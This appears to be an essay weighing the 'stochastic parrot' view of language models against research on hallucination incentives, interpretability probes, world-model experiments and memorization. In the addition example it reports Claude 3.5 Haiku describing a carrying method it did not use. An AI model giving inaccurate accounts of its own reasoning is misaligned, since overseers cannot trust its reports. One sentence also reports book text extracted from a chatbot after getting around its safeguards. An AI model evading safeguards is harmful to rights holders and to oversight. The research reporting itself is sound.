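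Some errors come from a model's limitations rather than from missing facts. An n-gram model, for example, can err when the word that matters lies outside its window. DeepSeek-V3 showed a different limitation when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, probably in part because its tokens are groups of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

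This theory partly agrees with the parrot account. In the theory, the same process produces true and false statements, and the pretraining penalty doesn't mark any statement as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, doesn't have a concept of truth in the ordinary sense. In that version, a fact is whatever could appear in the kind of document the model trains on, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

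But the theory doesn't depend on the process claim or the world-model claim. The proof applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to its data, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, and the data can include pictures. Kalai and colleagues note that people also produce one word at a time. The proof also doesn't assume that the system lacks a model of the world, since such a model wouldn't reveal an arbitrary date such as a birthday. The parrot account therefore predicts invented birthdays, but they are no reason to prefer it to accounts in which models have more abilities.

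### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model that is 30% sure of a date can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for admitting ignorance, so guessing always gives a higher expected score, as it does for a student in a multiple-choice exam. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

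They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is 30% sure can expect

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

points for guessing. It should therefore decline, while a model that is 90% sure can expect 0.6 points and should answer.

This explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it from incentives and don't test it by training models under different scoring rules. It also assumes that models carry usable information about how likely they are to be right, because a threshold can't help without it. That information would be hard to explain under the strong parrot hypothesis.

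### What models register about their own answers

There is good evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. Models also gave informative estimates of the probability that their own answers to open questions were true. When models were trained to predict whether they could answer a question, their predictions partly carried over to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated there.

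Calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated but has no information about anyone's birthday. The probabilities in these experiments were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, which is stronger evidence. Post-training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its accuracy closely after pretraining and much less closely after reinforcement learning.

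Other researchers have looked for truth in models' internal activity. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes were right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes of this kind generalized badly to simple negations. This failure is serious because a probe that accepts the false sentence "Paris is not in France" may be detecting that "Paris" and "France" often occur together, as the parrot account would predict.

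*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) answered part of this criticism. Its probes did better on new topics when the training statements included opposites, and changing a model's internal activity along the direction the probes found could make it treat false statements as true. The researchers also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text, and these were poor at identifying true statements where truth and probability diverged. So the truth probes had found something other than how probable a sentence was. It is harder to determine whether they had found truth or what most writers accept, because the two coincide for statements about which country a city is in.

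The most direct evidence is about whether a model recognizes the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found internal directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a particular athlete, film, city or song. Strengthening the signal for an unknown entity made the chat model refuse questions about famous entities, and strengthening the signal for a known entity made it invent details about entities that didn't exist. The researchers had found these directions in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

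In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A set of internal features that favors declining to answer is active by default, but other features suppress it when a question mentions a familiar name. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, it replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

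This mechanism suggests how some hallucinations arise. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the information to answer the question. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, models similarly tended to decline questions about entirely made-up things but filled in details about obscure things that do exist.

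### What a defender can answer

These findings count against the strong parrot hypothesis. If word co-occurrence explained everything, a model would produce the most likely date or sport whether or not it had the relevant fact, and no internal state would determine whether it answered. The findings also undermine the claim that a model produces true and false statements in exactly the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku draws on stored facts to answer about Jordan, but it answers about Batkin only if something overrides its refusal.

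A defender can reply that familiarity is a surface statistic. A program could count how often each name occurs in the training text and decline to answer below a certain number, without containing any facts about athletes. This is a reasonable answer to the work on known entities, and it may describe much of what the signal measures. But it gives up the view that the model only continues the text in the likeliest way, because it adds a check on what information the model has stored. It also works less well for the probes that distinguish truth from probability.

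One could also reply that these internal states track agreement among texts and have no connection to the world. If nearly every source repeated the same mistake, a model trained only on those sources would have no way to detect it. This preserves a version of the world-model claim, though someone who had learned geography only from atlases would be in the same position.

The findings do less to challenge Bender's own claims. A signal that suppresses a refusal is not an intention to inform anyone, so her claim about intent is unaffected. A defender can also cite Liang and colleagues' results to argue that a model may carry information about the truth without using it in what it writes. That is correct, and it may matter more to users. But on this explanation, models state falsehoods because of what training rewards, not because they lack any reference to the world.

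### Error rates in 2026

How often models hallucinate depends heavily on the questions and on what one counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of specialized facts in fields like law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't correct, so it measures how often a model answers when it should have admitted ignorance. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

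Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 questions in 100 and declined or gave a partial answer on only 10. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it was right on about 59 questions in 100, was wrong on 5, and declined or gave a partial answer on 36. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much less likely to state a falsehood. The contrast was sharper in the spring. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.5 the most accurate model, at 57%, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that its hallucination rate was about 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

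All of these systems began by learning to predict text, so prediction alone can't explain such large differences between them. The differences fit better with Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing is a policy developers can encourage or discourage.

Search tools usually reduce errors, but not always. The table compares hallucination rates for the same models with and without search. The overall figure for *HalluHard* comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, and the last row comes from charts that OpenAI published for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

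| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluHard*, all subjects | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| *HalluHard*, Python questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 30.0% | 11.3% |
| *HalluHard*, Python questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| FActScore | GPT-5 Thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

*HalluHard* tests models on 950 difficult questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. On the research and medical questions, the models hallucinated more as the conversation went on. Everyday use is less demanding. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's factual claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for its older model o3.

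Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores for questions that models must answer from memory and for a separate set that they can answer by searching. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the first and 73.2% on the second, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The parrot account can explain why search helps, because the search results contain the right words and the model only has to restate them. But the model still has to choose what to look up and which result answers the question. When the search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess.

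## Do language models build internal models of the world?

The world-model claim concerns what a language model contains when it has no access to a search engine. Floridi and colleagues hold that text-only models rely only on correlations in their data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly write that a model asked for directions has no memories of the place. Researchers can check such statements by looking inside a model. The clearest results come from small networks trained on game moves or taxi routes, because in those cases researchers know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

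### Reading and changing internal activity

Suppose researchers want to know whether the list of numbers that a transformer computes for a token contains the color of a disc on a game board. They collect many examples of the list, each with the true color, and train a probe to predict the color. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the list is x = (0.5, 2, −1.5) and the probe has learned the weights w = (1, 0, −1), its score is

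$$w \cdot x = 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 2$$

and a positive score means "black". If the probe is usually right about examples it didn't train on, the model's activity carries information about the disc.

A probe may find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use. Similarly, someone could estimate a car's speed from the sound of its engine, even though the speedometer doesn't depend on the sound. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself. If the activity contains only a record of the moves so far, a large enough probe could learn the rules of the game and reconstruct the board from that record.

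To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activity so that the probe gives a different answer, then let the model continue. In the example, subtracting 2w from x gives (−1.5, 2, 0.5) and lowers the score to −2, which means "white". If the model now predicts the moves that would be legal if the disc were white, its output depends on whatever the researchers changed. If its predictions stay the same, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use.

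### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of up to 60 tokens such as "C5" and "D6". The network learned only to predict the next token, without being given the board, the rules or any indication of which squares are neighbors. Its top prediction for new games broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization as the explanation,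 the researchers trained another version without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games it couldn't have seen.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network, whose activity preserves some trace of the moves. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network but about 25% on the untrained one. Since these probes had the same chance to learn the rules from either network, most of the difference must come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

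For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal record of one square in each of 1,000 positions and compared its predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the change and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the hardest for the strong parrot hypothesis to explain. No sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board, so the frequencies of sequences can't indicate which moves it allows.

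A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done badly. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The color is then

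$$\text{color} = m \times t$$

where 1 stands for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them, so it would miss the color even if the network recorded m and t perfectly. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. Adding the direction that such a probe had found, much as in the three-number example, reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

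Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't account for everything it does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board, and this happened more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the legal moves. Changing the internal representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the representation and simpler rules.

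Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them. A probe alone would not reveal whether a model uses the board in its predictions, which seems to depend on the model's depth. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that deeper models use the board but shallow ones do not.

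Othello-GPT was trained only to predict form, so it is a language model in Bender and Koller's sense, except that game transcripts aren't a human language. This difference matters because the moves of a game completely determine the board, while no amount of English text completely determines the state of the world. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction can produce a world model, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

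### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tests a case closer to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about Java. Its programs steer a robot named Karel around an 8×8 grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Each of the 500,000 training texts contains five pairs of grids, each pair showing the grid before and after the program runs, followed by the program. The texts never describe the grid between commands.

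After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs. A fifth of the way through training, it answered every pair with nine commands to pick up a marker. It then produced varied, well-formed programs that were mostly wrong, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 90% only in the last quarter of training.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command the model wrote. On a combined measure, linear probes scored 63.2% and the most flexible probes 82.3%. The scores rose during the second half of training along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

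The model's activity might have contained only a list of commands, with these probes working out the robot's positions themselves. To test this, the researchers swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", calculated where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict those positions from the same activity. If the activity contained only the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. But the linear probes dropped to 57.3% and the flexible ones to 80.6%. When the researchers reassigned the commands more drastically, for example so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, the scores were 53.1% and 76.1%.

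So the activity contains more than a list of commands, but the flexible probes evidently computed much of the answer themselves. The drastic reassignment is also a less fair comparison than the swap. Two of the original commands leave the robot in place, facing the same way, while after the reassignment all five normally turn or move it, which makes its path harder to track. The swap avoids this problem, and its drop is only 1.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the probe. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands rather than the model's activity, so their experiment, unlike the Othello ones, doesn't establish that the model uses its record of the robot.

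They also suggest that the model represents situations its program has yet to reach, but the evidence for this is thin. When predicting one command ahead, the best probes scored 79.2%, lower than the 83.9% scored by assuming that nothing would change. Two commands ahead, the probes did slightly better than that assumption, at 77.3% against 75.6%.

Bender and Koller had conceded that a system might learn what code means from unit tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognize and interpret them. The pairs of grids serve as unit tests. Nobody equipped the model to interpret them, yet it learned the commands' effects well enough to write new programs, so that condition was unnecessary. This experiment doesn't test their original example, in which the training text contains code but no results.

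### Taxis in Manhattan

A program can make legal moves at a high rate without tracking the state of the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for stricter tests.

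Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gave a start and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "N" and "SW". One model learned from shortest paths, another from paths that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn. The first found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

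The stricter test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns are possible after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the street map.

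Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, came to a different conclusion about the random-walk model after examining its internal activity. They found directions in that activity that correspond to individual intersections. When a ride was one turn from its destination, they used these directions to change the model's internal position to another intersection, where the correct final turn was different. The model chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It chose that turn in 8% of trials when they used directions for random intersections, and never when they left its internal position unchanged.

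The same model also tracks the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this information, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places. Making legal turns and heading toward the destination are therefore separate abilities in this model, and a test that combines them can't show which one has failed.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position, even though it has learned a good map. Its activity at each step consists of 1,600 numbers, too few to give every intersection a direction of its own, so the directions overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation rare in the training data, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then override it. Reinforcing the correct intersection after every turn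 raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the stricter test, the researchers could read the correct shared intersection from the activity after both routes, although the model failed the test on 94 of the pairs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had raised the related concern that some of the original test trips required planning over longer distances than the training data did.

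The table combines results from both groups. Vafa and colleagues measured how often a ride stayed valid when random legal turns replaced some of the model's choices, and Beckmann and colleagues measured what they could read from the models' activity.

| Result | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid rides, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
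| Valid rides, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets recovered from internal activity | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The criticism therefore fails for the random-walk model but holds for the other two. The model that was best at finding short routes had a very poor map and could hardly cope with a wrong turn. It had learned from rides without detours, and predicting those rides apparently didn't require a full map. Something like the parrot account describes this model quite well, though even this model can keep track of direction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remark about directions is likewise nearly true for one kind of training data and false for another, even though the training objective is the same.

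### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts the movements of planets also learns why they move as they do. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately because he had worked out that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

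The force F between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them, and a constant, G. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a prediction accounts for, and its maximum is 1. They then trained the same model further to predict the force on each planet and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was

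$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler system the true masses and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that the transformer hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence that the model had no world model of any kind, because Kepler described orbits accurately without Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks into this possibility, and first identifies a problem with how the original model received positions. Each coordinate had 7,000 possible tokens that started out unrelated to one another, so the model had to learn from the data that neighboring tokens stand for neighboring places. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force.

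Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. When a transformer received 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When it received only the last two positions, the probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse less well. The transformers that received 100 positions made better predictions.

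A model can predict very well by fitting curves, so training it to predict doesn't necessarily lead it to the deeper explanation. In this experiment, the researchers had to restrict the information available to the transformer before the forces appeared clearly. Their evidence comes from probes, and transformers that output coordinates aren't strictly language models. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of why the original model might have failed than of what a language model would learn about physics.

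### Places and colors

Large language models train on text about nearly everything, and nobody can write down the complete world model they ought to have, so researchers have mostly looked for pieces of one. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They trained linear probes to predict the location of each place and the date of each person, work or headline, and reported high accuracy on names the probes hadn't trained on.

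Some of that accuracy comes from spelling. A town with "ł" in its name is probably in Poland, and a probe could pick up on this even if the model had no information about the town. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-analyzes the results and attributes half to two-thirds of the R² for places in the world and in the United States to spelling. But the probes also recovered 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained. If spelling alone gave an R² of 0.5 and a probe reached 0.85, for example, the probe would have made up

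$$\frac{0.85 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 70\%$$

of the difference. Most of the remaining result therefore reflects real information about places. For locations within New York City, the smallest Llama 2 model reached an R² of only about 0.22, and the re-analysis couldn't separate a map of the city from cues in the names. By contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections from the random-walk taxi model with an R² of 0.988. Llama 2 had read vastly more text, but little of it would have listed the turns from one corner to the next.

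Color is a harder test of learning from text, because a model trained only on text has never seen any. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of color words with a standard map of human color perception. Li and colleagues describe the result for BERT as a geometric connection between the two. That connection makes Julian Michael's octopus, which worked out the relations among color words before it came ashore, seem more realistic.

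Which things have which colors is harder to learn from text, because people seldom mention what everyone can see. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the colors of 521 common objects and compared the ratings with what books and language models suggest. In the books, a color word came before the names of objects with one typical color 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any color, such as shirts.

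GPT-2 and two models similar to BERT inherited this distortion. Their answers matched the colors mentioned in text more closely than the colors people reported. For objects with a typical color, GPT-2 chose that color only about 40% of the time, even when the researchers used the most favorable wording of the question for each object. Versions of CLIP, which was also trained on pictures, showed less of the distortion but still had some. These models are old, and a current chatbot is unlikely to get the color of bananas wrong. But their mistakes fit the parrot account closely, because the models reproduced what people say about bananas where it differs from what bananas are like.

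### Two steps, a sum and a rhyme

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers intervened on the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized chatbot. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had evidently used an intermediate fact that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. At the same time, it used a more direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", of the sort one would expect from words that often occur together.

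Keller and Eisenmann say that circuits like this support multi-step symbolic reasoning. The Texas result is the closest to the Othello intervention among the large-model results discussed here. It suggests that the model connects cities, states and capitals in a way that lets it recombine them, although a few connected facts are much less than a complete board.

The model added 36 and 59 using two sets of features. One estimated the total roughly, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the rough estimate were "between 88 and 97", for example, the answer would have to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which it had not used. Its explanation probably came from the way people explain addition in text.

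The researchers also asked the model to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. This is much better evidence of planning than the probes in the Karel experiment, because changing the planned word changed the whole line leading up to it. The result counts against the view that a model only produces whichever word usually comes next, but it has little to do with the world-model claim, because the plan concerned the poem's wording.

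The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples show what Claude 3.5 Haiku could do in particular cases, but not how it usually arrived at its answers.

### Collections of shortcuts

Such mechanisms can look more like a collection of tricks than a model. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found that individual neurons in several models followed narrow rules, such as becoming active when a result fell within a certain range. None of these rules was a general method of adding, and the models hadn't memorized the sums either. Vafa and colleagues cite this work, along with a similar finding about Othello, to support their view that models rely on rules that don't carry over to new tasks.

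Their own Othello experiment supports the same conclusion. They took a network that could predict legal moves and trained it further to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The network seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

A collection of rules can still produce a correct and general answer. If a rough total is accurate enough, it and the last digit determine a sum exactly. If it isn't, the answer will typically be wrong by ten, an unlikely mistake for someone who had memorized the sum. The strong hypothesis allows only patterns in the order and proximity of tokens, and rules about the size of a total are not patterns of that kind. Finding shortcuts therefore counts against that hypothesis, even though it supports the broader suspicion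 that models lack unified methods.

A model can also use shortcuts and still have a world model. Othello-GPT could use many small rules to work out who holds each square, then use the result to choose a move. The interventions show that its predictions depend on its internal board, whatever rules produced it. In the random-walk taxi model, intersections that allow the same turns have similar internal directions, as do Othello boards that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that this similarity makes errors less harmful, because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other. The model could still tell nearly every intersection apart.

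The shortcut reply now supports only a warning about reliability. Vafa and colleagues gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 on the consistency test used on the taxi models, a weakness that its answers to the ordinary puzzles did not reveal.

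### From a map to Manhattan

According to the 2021 passage, a language model's text is not grounded in *any* model of the world. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model, both trained only on prediction, are counterexamples, because changing the internal board or map changes the output in the expected way. The evidence for large models is less complete. The Texas experiment is a similar intervention on a much smaller piece of knowledge, and most results on places and colors come from probes.

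A defender of the stochastic parrot account can fall back on the weaker claim that these world models are partial and unreliable. The shortest-path taxi model, the seating puzzles and the green bananas all support that. The claim is useful, but it concerns how much of the world a language model represents and how consistently it uses that representation, both of which can differ between two models with the same training objective. The claim also applies to people, who can usually find their way around a city even if they could draw only a poor map of it.

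Even a perfect internal map wouldn't settle the meaning claim, for the same reason that the octopus couldn't tell coconuts from mangos. If an ant colony's tunnels were connected exactly like Manhattan's streets, a model trained on a matching record of the ants' movements would be identical to the taxi model. Beckmann and colleagues point out that their model meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing something: its internal structure matches the streets, and it uses the match to navigate. But the same structure would also match the tunnels, so whatever makes it a map of Manhattan must lie partly outside the model.

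However, very little information from outside the text would be enough to connect such a map to real places. Someone who had the taxi model's map and knew what the compass directions meant would need to identify only one intersection on the ground to find all the others that the streets lead to.

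## Do language models produce anything beyond recombined training text?

A model could contain an accurate map and still write only what its training text already contains. The claim that a model combines sequences it has observed is about how it writes, and researchers can check part of that claim directly by searching the training text for the phrases the model produces.

### Counting new phrases

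They usually search for one phrase length at a time. The n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-word sequences that appear nowhere in the training data:

$$\text{novelty}(n) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences absent from the training data}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the text}}$$

Take again the training text made up of three copies of "The sailor opened the cage and fed the parrot" and two of "The farmer opened the stable and fed the horse". An n-gram model that looks at the last two words can write "The sailor opened the stable and fed the parrot". All seven three-word sequences in this sentence occur in the training data, so its 3-novelty is zero. But its 4-novelty is one sixth, its 5-novelty is three fifths, and every sequence of seven or more words is new. The model chooses between "sailor" and "farmer", "cage" and "stable", and "parrot" and "horse",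 each time with odds of three to two and without regard to its earlier choices. It repeats a training sentence with probability

$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$$

so 72% of its sentences are new. New word sequences alone are therefore no evidence against the parrot account, and the word "stochastic" allows for them anyway.

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021), Tom McCoy and colleagues compared text from GPT-2 and three smaller models with human writing that the models hadn't trained on. The models' short phrases were less novel than people's, but their larger structures, such as whole sentences, were at least as novel. A model sometimes copied more than 1,000 words in a row. William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar found nearly the opposite in 2024 with the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Phrases of up to four tokens were more novel in the models'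 text than in people's, and longer phrases were less novel. Larger models copied more, as did models set to favor the most likely tokens. The comparison with people evidently depends on the choice of models, settings and human texts.

How much a model copies also depends on the passage. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) took excerpts from books and measured the probability that a model would continue them with exactly the right 50 tokens. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. To have an even chance over 50 tokens, a model must give each correct token an average probability of

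$$0.5^{1/50} \approx 0.986$$

which leaves almost no room for variation. The same model had memorized very little of most other books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extended the method to commercial chatbots. They recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

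When a language model reproduces passages from a book word for word, it is parroting in the ordinary sense, and more literally than the claim that models recombine training text requires. But this happens mostly with famous books, which the training data probably contain many times over, and when someone supplies the opening words. It is weak evidence about how a model answers a question whose answer isn't in its training data.

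### Tracing an answer to its sources

A model might also copy an answer without copying its wording. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents that contributed most to particular answers. The obvious method is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. The researchers estimated the effect instead:

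$$\text{influence}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here L(x) is the training penalty on document x, and its gradient ∇L(x) measures how the penalty changes with each parameter. The matrix H measures how sharply the total penalty curves, which determines how far the parameters move when x gets more weight. The log-probability of the answer is f, and its gradient ∇f measures how that movement changes it. In a model with one parameter, if ∇L(x) is −0.2, H is 2 and ∇f is 0.5, the influence is 0.05, so giving the document more weight would make the answer slightly more likely.

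Ruis and colleagues applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

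The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents, and the answers to the intermediate steps usually didn't either. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others too, although the questions used different numbers. Many of the most influential documents for these questions explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did so. The models also relied less on any single document for the mathematics than for the facts.

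So the parrot account fits the factual answers fairly well, but in the mathematical ones the models seem to have applied a method. This supports the idea that a model can learn a procedure from worked examples and apply it to new numbers, which the strong parrot hypothesis rules out. The evidence is limited because the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, the influence scores are approximations, and the researchers chose kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. The methods were also in the training text, so a defender of the parrot account can still say that the models recombined known procedures.

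### Languages nobody had written in

Zimmerman and colleagues tested the strong hypothesis with invented languages, which make it harder to rely on familiar text. The prompts described each language in English and gave no examples of correct output. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with its written reasoning on and off, OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained. Each produced 50 answers per task.

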